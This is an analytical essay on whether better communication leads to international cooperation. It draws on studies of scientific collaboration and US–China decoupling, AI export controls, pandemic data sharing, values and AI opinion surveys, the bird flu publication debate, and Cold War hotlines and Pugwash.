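Collaboration between researchers in different countries fell more steeply with distance in 2022 than in 2000, which suggests that the internet has not made location unimportant. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 39 million publications from 3,794 cities to estimate this effect, after allowing for how much each city publishes and which countries prefer to work together. The distance coefficient rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022. If it works like the exponent in a gravity model, doubling the distance between cities reduced collaboration by about 23% in 2000 and 28% in 2022.

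Scientific collaboration has nevertheless grown at most distances, though apparently faster between cities that are closer together. By contrast, distance had almost no effect on international citations after the same kind of adjustment. Scientists read and use work from anywhere, as Negroponte expected, but still prefer to collaborate with people nearby.

Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 researchers who moved abroad. These researchers then wrote far fewer papers with people in the country they had left, even though they could still email them, and gradually wrote more with people in their new country. Living in the same place evidently still leads to partnerships that the internet does not create.

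Cheap flights may explain part of the growth in international work. Christian Catalini and two colleagues found that when a low-cost airline opened a route between two American cities, collaboration between chemists in those cities rose by between 30% and 110%. Some European teams are international because their grants require it. The European Union's main research programme generally funds only projects that include organisations from at least three countries.

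The spread of science to more countries would also raise the figure, even if scientists' habits and means of communication stayed the same. Suppose one country has 80% of scientists, another has 20%, and they all choose partners at random. About 32% of partnerships would cross the border. If the second country grew to match the first, the share would be 50%. All these changes happened in the same decades as the spread of the internet, so the rise from 16% to 22% doesn't measure the internet's effect. The evidence from Bitnet is a better guide, and it suggests a real effect that was strongest over short distances.

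Better communication tools can remove a reason to collaborate. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* by authors who were not native English speakers. The odds that such a paper had an English-speaking co-author were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2019, and they fell steeply from 2023 onwards. The timing suggests that authors who can correct their English with a language model need native speakers less. But the study covers only one journal, and political tension over the same years could have had a similar effect.

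### The United States and China since 2019

The second part of Negroponte's prediction has gone wrong where there is political tension. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, uses more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, including AI. Joint work between American and Chinese researchers on these technologies grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and then fell. Nearly half of China's international collaborations included an American in 2016, and just over a quarter do now.

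ASPI also reports a sharper fall in "collaboration intensity", which is the joint output of the US and China divided by the geometric average of their individual outputs. This measure is almost back to its 2005 level. It exaggerates the decline in collaboration because it also falls when Chinese output grows. If Chinese output doubled while American output and joint output stayed the same, the measure would fall by 29%. But joint output has also fallen, and growth in Chinese output can't explain that.

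American and Chinese researchers still collaborate extensively. NCSES reports that in 2024 Chinese researchers remained the most common foreign co-authors of American ones, appearing on roughly 55,000 papers, or 23% of America's international papers.

### What American investigations did

The fall followed a change in American policy. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign money and influence. That year the Justice Department also began its China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and technology theft. By July 2021, NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affected the much larger number of scientists with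 Chinese partners.

Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-written papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to them fell by about 10%. The gap first appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Several of the 12 scientists they interviewed were less willing to start projects with people in China. The investigations therefore seem to have deterred many more people than they targeted.

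*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 American scientists who had at least three earlier Chinese collaborations with similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese collaborations received 17.5% less federal funding per year and were more likely to change topics. By the end of 2021, about 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Some may have stopped applying for grants, so the funding gap doesn't show that agencies rejected them. Either way, the government could discourage collaboration without blocking communication, because scientists depend on grants and visas, which governments still control.

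Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, doubts that such policies changed the direction of research much. The international share of Chinese papers fell in every field after 2018, but it fell less in fields with obvious military uses. The drop was 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, and 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. A policy aimed at sensitive research should have produced the reverse. Wagner attributes most of the decline to the growth of research inside China. Her counts support this, since they imply that the number of international papers from China rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025.

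Wagner and ASPI can both be right, because Wagner counts China's work with all foreign countries, while the decline ASPI reports is in work with the United States. Chinese researchers could keep up their international work by finding other partners. Clarivate finds that their collaboration with Britain, Germany and Australia has recovered since a dip in 2021–22, while collaboration with the United States has not. ASPI reports that Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to 8th among China's partners between 2005 and 2024. Wagner's data can't show how much joint work in sensitive fields would have grown without the restrictions.

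This result is fairly hopeful for science as a whole, since researchers can still work with other countries when a government blocks collaboration with one. It is less hopeful for technology risk, because joint papers with Saudi Arabia don't help American and Chinese researchers understand each other's work.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries also proposed restrictions, publishing a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or license, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register certain transfers in advance.

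The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This is consistent with part of Negroponte's argument, because no ministry can withdraw a paper that anyone can download. The government can exert control earlier, when a laboratory decides whether to publish. According to the ministry's explanation in the state news agency (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*), new open-source releases and joint research using foreign resources would qualify for nearly immediate licences. That is a light burden, but the ministry could tighten the procedure later.

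The list also has a safety purpose. Xie and Huang report that China would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences to export AI that helps find security flaws in software. The ministry argues that such tools could endanger everyone if terrorists or criminals obtained them. On that view, some scientific isolationism is desirable, and the difficulty is getting rival governments to restrict the same technologies.

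### Sharing and dividing work during the pandemic

The clearest case of a scientist sharing results against a government's orders came during COVID-19. In early January 2020 Chinese health officials told laboratories not to publish anything about the new virus without permission. On 11 January the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague in Sydney, Edward Holmes, post the virus's genome on a public website. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification", but by then researchers around the world had the sequence. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days, without needing a sample of the virus.

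The mechanism Negroponte described worked here, but with a delay. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before it was shared. Sharing was also limited when the data might embarrass the government that held them. A World Health Organization (WHO) team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 asked for the raw records of 174 early patients and, according to one of its members, received only a summary.

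Dividing up the work was slower but also succeeded in some cases. The WHO's Solidarity trial enrolled 11,330 patients at 405 hospitals in 30 countries and showed by October 2020 that four existing drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, did little or nothing for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. A single hospital would have needed many years to treat enough patients to establish this.

Caroline Fry and colleagues found that papers from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic were written by smaller teams from fewer countries than earlier coronavirus research. Researchers in a hurry probably turned to partners they already knew. Yet American and Chinese researchers together wrote 4.9% of the world's coronavirus papers, up from 3.6% before the pandemic. An urgent common danger could evidently outweigh political tension for a while, at least among scientists with existing ties.

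### Joint research on AI safety

AI research has followed the general pattern. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites figures showing that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. It links a later fall in the international share of machine-learning papers to reduced collaboration between the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and describe a split into rival networks since 2022.

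These counts don't separate safety research from the rest. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety made up only about 2% of AI research, so cross-border work on it could grow or collapse without visibly changing the totals. It could grow because a method for making a model more honest gives a rival little advantage, or collapse because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal how to make it do so.

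Joint testing is more direct evidence of coordinated research. In 2024 government AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial in which they tested the same Meta model and compared their methods. In a later exercise, institutes from several governments tested two models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in others. They divided the work, since each institute could contribute speakers that others lacked. China took no part, although one of the languages was Mandarin. The International AI Safety Report includes Chinese experts, but its contributors review existing research and don't run experiments together.

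### Bird flu and the case for holding back

Open exchange spreads dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced altered forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread between people. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might be enough to start a pandemic.

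Researchers who monitor wild viruses could use a list of these mutations to recognise a strain that was becoming more dangerous, but the list would also spare someone who wanted to make such a strain much of the trial and error that went into producing it. In December 2011 a panel advising the American government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

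The compromise failed because health officials in countries with bird flu needed the full results, and nobody had a system for sharing the details only with them. It also raised a question of fairness, because Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia, which had earlier withheld samples in protest at how little poorer countries got in return. Secrecy might not have lasted anyway, since Fouchier had already described his work at a conference and a second laboratory had reached a similar result. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The American panel agreed in March after both teams revised their papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published within months.

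The six dissenters had a serious argument, since a mistaken publication can't be reversed. Withholding results also gets harder as more laboratories learn to do the work. If ten laboratories know something dangerous and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all ten do is only 60%. The leak need not be malicious. Bostrom and two colleagues later named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people each decide separately whether to release something, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

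People who discuss the decision first can avoid this, and the flu researchers partly did. In January 2012, 39 of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible, much as geneticists had paused some of their work before the Asilomar meeting of 1975. The pause ended up lasting about a year, while governments wrote stricter safety rules. Few laboratories could do these experiments, their leaders knew one another, and most relied on public funders who could stop paying anyone who continued the experiments.

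## Surveys of whether values and worries have converged

The flu researchers who paused their experiments were a few dozen people with similar goals. Limiting a technology that many countries can build requires far wider agreement. Optimists expect this agreement to grow as people everywhere get the same information and come to want the same things. Surveys that use the same questions in many countries can test the second step of this claim, that shared beliefs lead to shared goals.

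### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. They used data on 406,185 people in 76 countries from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed samples of ordinary people in seven rounds since 1981. Every round included the same 40 questions on values, such as whether divorce can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which grows as countries move further apart.

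Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, found that countries diverged on 27 of 40 questions and that variation between them rose 28% overall. Variation rose 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Answers diverged most on questions about how far individuals may depart from what their group expects.

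Australia and Pakistan are an example of this divergence. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% when the country was first surveyed to 18% in the latest round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Most of the divergence between countries came from rich Western countries, which grew more tolerant of individual choice while average views in Asia and Africa hardly changed. However, neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values roughly doubled, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last, though similar wealth remained a better predictor at 0.59.

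New countries kept joining the survey, which could have made the sample more varied. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries surveyed in all three decades (the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s), and these countries also differed more from one another in the later decades than in the 1990s.

Other researchers have found values in many countries moving in the same direction. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the 1990s and 2010s and found a general shift towards the values of rich, individualist countries. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards such values between 1960 and 2011. But countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart if they move at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, for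 example, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

Europe is a clearer exception. *United in diversity?* compared surveys from 1992 to 2011 and found that the longer a country had belonged to the European Union, the closer its values were to those of the founding members. Members also share laws, courts and a labour market, so this supports an effect of common institutions at least as much as an effect of contact.

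### Why the internet may not be the cause

The divergence came too early for the internet to be an obvious cause. Among the 33 countries with steady survey coverage, values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but no further in the 2010s, when mobile internet spread to much of the world. If going online drove national values apart, the gap should have widened fastest in the 2010s. This doesn't show that the internet brought values together either, because some other cause of divergence may have weakened at the same time.

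Jackson and Medvedev also tested which features of a country predicted how far its values were from the global median. National income predicted this distance, mainly in Europe, but an index of globalisation did not. The income result is only a correlation. Hong Kong's return from British to Chinese rule in 1997, for example, could have affected its people's values regardless of changes in their incomes or internet access.

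Talhelm proposes that growing wealth gives people the means to live by values they already hold. Within China, provinces with a history of rice farming, which required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, have more three-generation households and fewer divorces than wheat provinces. The correlation between rice farming and these family patterns rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although both kinds of province had grown much richer. With only about thirty provinces, this rise could easily be due to chance. Talhelm also mentions a mechanism closer to McLuhan's, in which contact makes people more aware of their differences and more attached to them. Surveys of national averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

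The evidence counts against the prediction that contact alone makes people's values alike. It is less clear how much this matters for technology risk. An Australian and a Pakistani who disagree about divorce may both want to prevent a pandemic, and none of the 40 questions concerned a common danger. Different values could still do harm by creating distrust, particularly when leaders exploit the differences. Jackson and Medvedev point out that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values.

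### Agreement that people can't see

Survey results on a specific danger, global warming, are more hopeful. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) added four questions about it to the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Almost 130,000 people answered, in 125 countries with 92% of the world's population. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more. The survey shows wide agreement, but it took place only once, so it can't show whether agreement has grown.

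The share of respondents willing to pay ranged from 30% to 93% across countries. It averaged 78% in the poorest fifth of countries and 62% in the richest fifth, which tend to emit more.

Andre and colleagues also asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, which was 26 points too low, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but think most others don't. It can block joint action because many people are conditional cooperators. Suppose someone will give only if at least half of the others do. She will refuse if she believes the figure is 43%, but agree if she learns it is 69%.

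Communication should be good at fixing this kind of mistake, since people only need to hear what others have already said, without changing their goals or giving up an advantage. In the survey, each extra point in a person's guess about others went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing to pay. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole error would raise willingness by about 12 points, to 81%. But people who are willing to pay may instead guess higher because they assume others are like them.

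The public may also be less mistaken than it looks, because some people probably guessed how many would really pay, which may be well below the number who say they would. Researchers check for insincere answers by comparing them with behavior such as donations, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. In an American sample, those who said they would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. So their answers were related to what they did, but a donation in a study is much smaller than a monthly payment for life.

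Researchers have run experiments that told people the true figure, with mixed results. In one by Andre and other colleagues, Americans divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who first learned how many Americans try to fight global warming gave about $12 more, and those who learned how many think people should do so gave about $16 more. These gains were only about 3% of the $450, though they were largest among people who doubted that climate change was a threat. A later experiment tested eleven kinds of message, including one that corrected pluralistic ignorance, on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. None of them made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

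The effect was larger in Saudi Arabia, where Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied about 500 young married men. Most privately thought women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Among those told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those not told. Months later, about 6% of the informed men's wives had interviewed for a job outside the home, compared with 1% of the other men's wives. The men mainly feared their neighbours' disapproval, and the new information gave them less reason to, whereas fighting global warming is expensive even when everybody approves.

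The climate survey asked people only about their compatriots. A treaty also depends on what people believe about foreigners, and telling Americans that other Americans are willing to pay does not reassure them about China.

### AI in rich and poor countries

Countries differ more about AI than about whether to fight global warming. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of American ones thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

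People can be enthusiastic about AI and still support limits on it. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international laws. It is less clear whom people would trust to write or enforce those laws. In the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

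Survey methods probably account for some of these differences. Words such as "concerned" and "excited" don't have exact equivalents in every language, and people in some countries are more inclined to choose the positive answer. Andre and colleagues used professional translators but still avoided the phrase "climate change", because some people might have thought it meant the seasons. Online panels in China also overrepresent well-educated city dwellers.

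Chinese respondents may be careful about what they say, too. In a study published in 2024, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party when researchers asked them directly. The researchers gave other people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. Support measured this way was between 50% and 70%. Questions about AI are less sensitive, but China's government promotes the technology heavily, and some people may give the answer they think the government wants.

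Averages can also make populations look more divided than their members are, because people with mixed feelings have to simplify them to answer a question with three options. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with users of the company's AI, Claude, in 159 countries. In these interviews, hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person instead of dividing people into camps. The interviewees were volunteers who already used Claude, so they can't represent their countries.

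### American parties

Americans are more worried about AI, and their opinions are better measured. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% were a year later, a difference small enough to be chance. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

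Democrats and Republicans largely agree on what the government should protect. About 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares in each party, thought it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more on avoiding environmental harm. A Republican and a Democrat may therefore agree that AI must stay under human control but disagree about a treaty that would slow the United States down.

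It is hard to say how far apart the parties are on the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points. About four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points. The difference may come from the methods, since YouGov recruits volunteers, NORC draws its panel at random, and the questions were not identical. Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, but two different polls can't establish that. Many people have no firm view. When Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% chose it.

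Support for regulation also crosses party lines. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans online in late 2025. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, though "a role" could mean anything from privacy rules to a ban on the most powerful systems. Only 15% of all respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts. The higher trust in experts is encouraging for anyone who wants a fact forum of the kind Drexler described, but most respondents still didn't trust the experts.

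### Agreeing about the present and not the future

People with access to the same facts can still expect very different futures. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, both surveyed in August 2026. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now but different answers about 2030.

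| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% for workers | 75% |
| AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

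The two groups seem to reason alike about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in how they think the labour market works. The last row of the table supports this, since staff already save more time with AI than other workers do.

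Selection probably also contributes, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company. Staff also have a financial interest in believing that their product will succeed. None of this makes their forecasts wrong, and they may know more. People close to the technology don't always reach the same conclusion. In an earlier comparison by Pew Research Center, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, while AI experts were more divided.

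The public's figures are less reliable than they appear in the table. The adults surveyed had signed up for an online survey panel. Between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Including them would lower the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the published share rose to 44%.

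These differing expectations matter for goals because most of the danger from AI lies in what it may do later. Even if two people agree about every current system, the one who expects AI to cover a quarter of her work will see less need for a burdensome international agreement than the one who expects it to cover three quarters. Aumann's theorem implies that honest people with the same starting assumptions should resolve such a difference by talking, but these two groups don't seem to share assumptions about how fast a technology will improve.

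### From public opinion to state policy

A goal that voters share may still not become their government's goal. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that most Americans think development is too fast. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Fewer than half of Americans considered competition with China a highly important part of AI policy, but a poll of Americans can't measure what a rival would do during a pause, which is the basis of his objection.

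A poll in China couldn't fully answer the question either, because the Chinese public has little power to make its government keep a promise. Democracies respond more to public opinion, but the climate survey suggests that opinion and policy are only weakly related in general. Countries where more people thought everyone should fight global warming had passed more climate laws, but the correlation was only 0.20, so differences in public support account for about 4% of the variation in the number of laws.

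## Hotlines, scientists' meetings and treaties on earlier technologies

Since 1945 governments and scientists have tried several times to limit dangerous technologies by talking. Some attempts led to agreements that lasted decades, one led to a treaty that a leading signatory secretly broke, and others led to nothing. In most cases the people who had to agree could reach one another easily, so the cases are mainly evidence about the later steps of the claim, from shared beliefs to joint action.

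### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its officials drew up a plan to put the technology under international control. The first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an authority with its own nuclear experts, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005) and insisted that no country should be able to veto it.

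The two rivals then talked for six months in a 12-member UN commission. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which suggest that Moscow responded to criticism. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within a month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. In December a UN committee unanimously passed an arms reduction resolution that used most of Molotov's wording.

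Although they agreed on paper, the two sides disagreed about what should happen first. Baruch wanted the United States to give up its bombs in stages, each after a further part of the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side "budged an inch". Putting controls first would have required the Soviet Union to open its laboratories and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had some. With the ban first, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Clearer explanations would not have solved this, because either order left one side relying on the other's promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

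On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Stalin may never have wanted a deal, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, the two sides failed to agree even though Stalin understood Truman's intentions.

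### The Cuban missile crisis and the first hotline

Communication between Washington and Moscow was much worse in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) shows that the embassy dated its translation 7 p.m. According to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), it took more than 12 hours to receive and translate Khrushchev's first long message, and a second had arrived by then. The two letters contradicted each other, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted.

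By 28 October both leaders were using the radio to avoid the delay. Khrushchev broadcast his decision to remove the missiles, and Kennedy answered "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

Slow messages made the crisis more dangerous, but the two sides still reached a settlement, partly because of a private conversation. The State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a secret meeting in which Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would soon leave Turkey, provided this stayed out of any public agreement. This gave Khrushchev something in return for backing down, and President Kennedy did not have to admit it.

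The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct line to American officials in 1958, but negotiations stalled until after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States made a formal proposal in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. It was easy to agree on because neither side gave up any weapons and a hotline is useful only if both sides have it. Optimists expect better communication to lead to shared goals, but here both governments already wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and that led them to improve their communication.

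The hotline carried typed messages. Its designers had considered a telephone, but feared that leaders might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be mistranslated.

### How the two leaders used the line in 1967

The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which Washington and Moscow supported opposite sides. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) follows the messages day by day. The Soviet Union had helped start the crisis on 12 May by telling Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Over the next three weeks Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli shipping, yet neither superpower used the hotline. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on 5 June, after the fighting had begun.

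The line helped most when one side could check what the other told it. Soviet media had claimed that American aircraft took part in the attack on Egypt, and American complaints through ordinary diplomatic channels had little effect. President Lyndon Johnson then complained over the hotline and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and Soviet media dropped the claim. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the inquiry, so the Americans kept disputing the claim after Soviet media had stopped making it.

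On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The hotline was meant for situations like this, in which both sides wanted to avoid a clash but unexplained aircraft could easily have caused one.

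Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson made no threat in reply and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the US 6th Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The fighting ended that day, partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted. Miller concludes that the hotline briefly made the crisis worse, because a fast channel carries threats as effectively as reassurance. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, sent Moscow a hotline message about the war between India and Pakistan to "keep up the pressure".

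Fast communication between leaders also helped less when their own officials were slow. On 6 June Johnson's reply on ceasefire terms reached Moscow 43 minutes after the American and Soviet ambassadors had begun to discuss the same terms in New York. The Soviet ambassador was still waiting for new instructions, and a deputy foreign minister eventually had to call him on an open line. For this reason, Simon and Simon consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation. They add that superpowers in a hurry may settle matters without consulting the allies whose fate is at stake.

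### Calls that China did not take

A hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to use it. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing called it a stray "civilian airship", according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Within hours the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry said it refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

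AP's *It just rang* (2023) reports that the equipment for the US-China military hotline worked. Under a 2008 agreement, either government can request a call, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Americans called but nobody picked up, and the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. The Chinese side did answer test calls and holiday greetings, according to a former official who had negotiated the system.

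There are two main explanations. Chinese generals can't improvise in a crisis, because political leaders must first confer and decide what to say. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline so they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. The second explanation is a serious objection to hotlines, because if a line makes provocations safer, a government that expects to be the target may prefer to leave its rival worried. In 1963, by contrast, both superpowers had just come close to nuclear war and feared an accident more than encouraging each other's provocations.

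An incident channel for AI, a standing line through which governments warn each other of a dangerous event, would face the same difficulty. Installing it would be much easier than getting both governments to answer during a quarrel.

### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1957, before the leaders of the two Cold War blocs had a hotline, the first Pugwash Conference brought together scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries. The conferences are the best-known example of Track II diplomacy, in which people without official positions discuss policy and report back to officials. Their most important achievement may have been helping to persuade the Soviet government to limit defences against nuclear missiles.

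American scientists had worked out two reasons to fear such defences. A rival could overwhelm a defence by building more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. Defences could also give an advantage to whichever side attacked first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles, its defence can stop the remaining 200. Without the defence, fear of retaliation with those 200 would deter the attack.

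Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group, argued for Soviet missile defences at a conference in India in 1964, according to British Pugwash (2025). *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which largely assesses the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's research, reports that he became more sympathetic to the American argument against them after further informal meetings that year. Soviet scientists could have read this argument in American journals, but the journals discussed it in terms of American interests. At the meetings, people they had come to trust could explain why the Soviet Union would also be safer without missile defences.

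The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The treaty is the best historical case for the claim that better communication leads to cooperation. Contact with American scientists seems to have changed the beliefs of Soviet scientists who had access to their country's leadership, and the leadership agreed to a limit that lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

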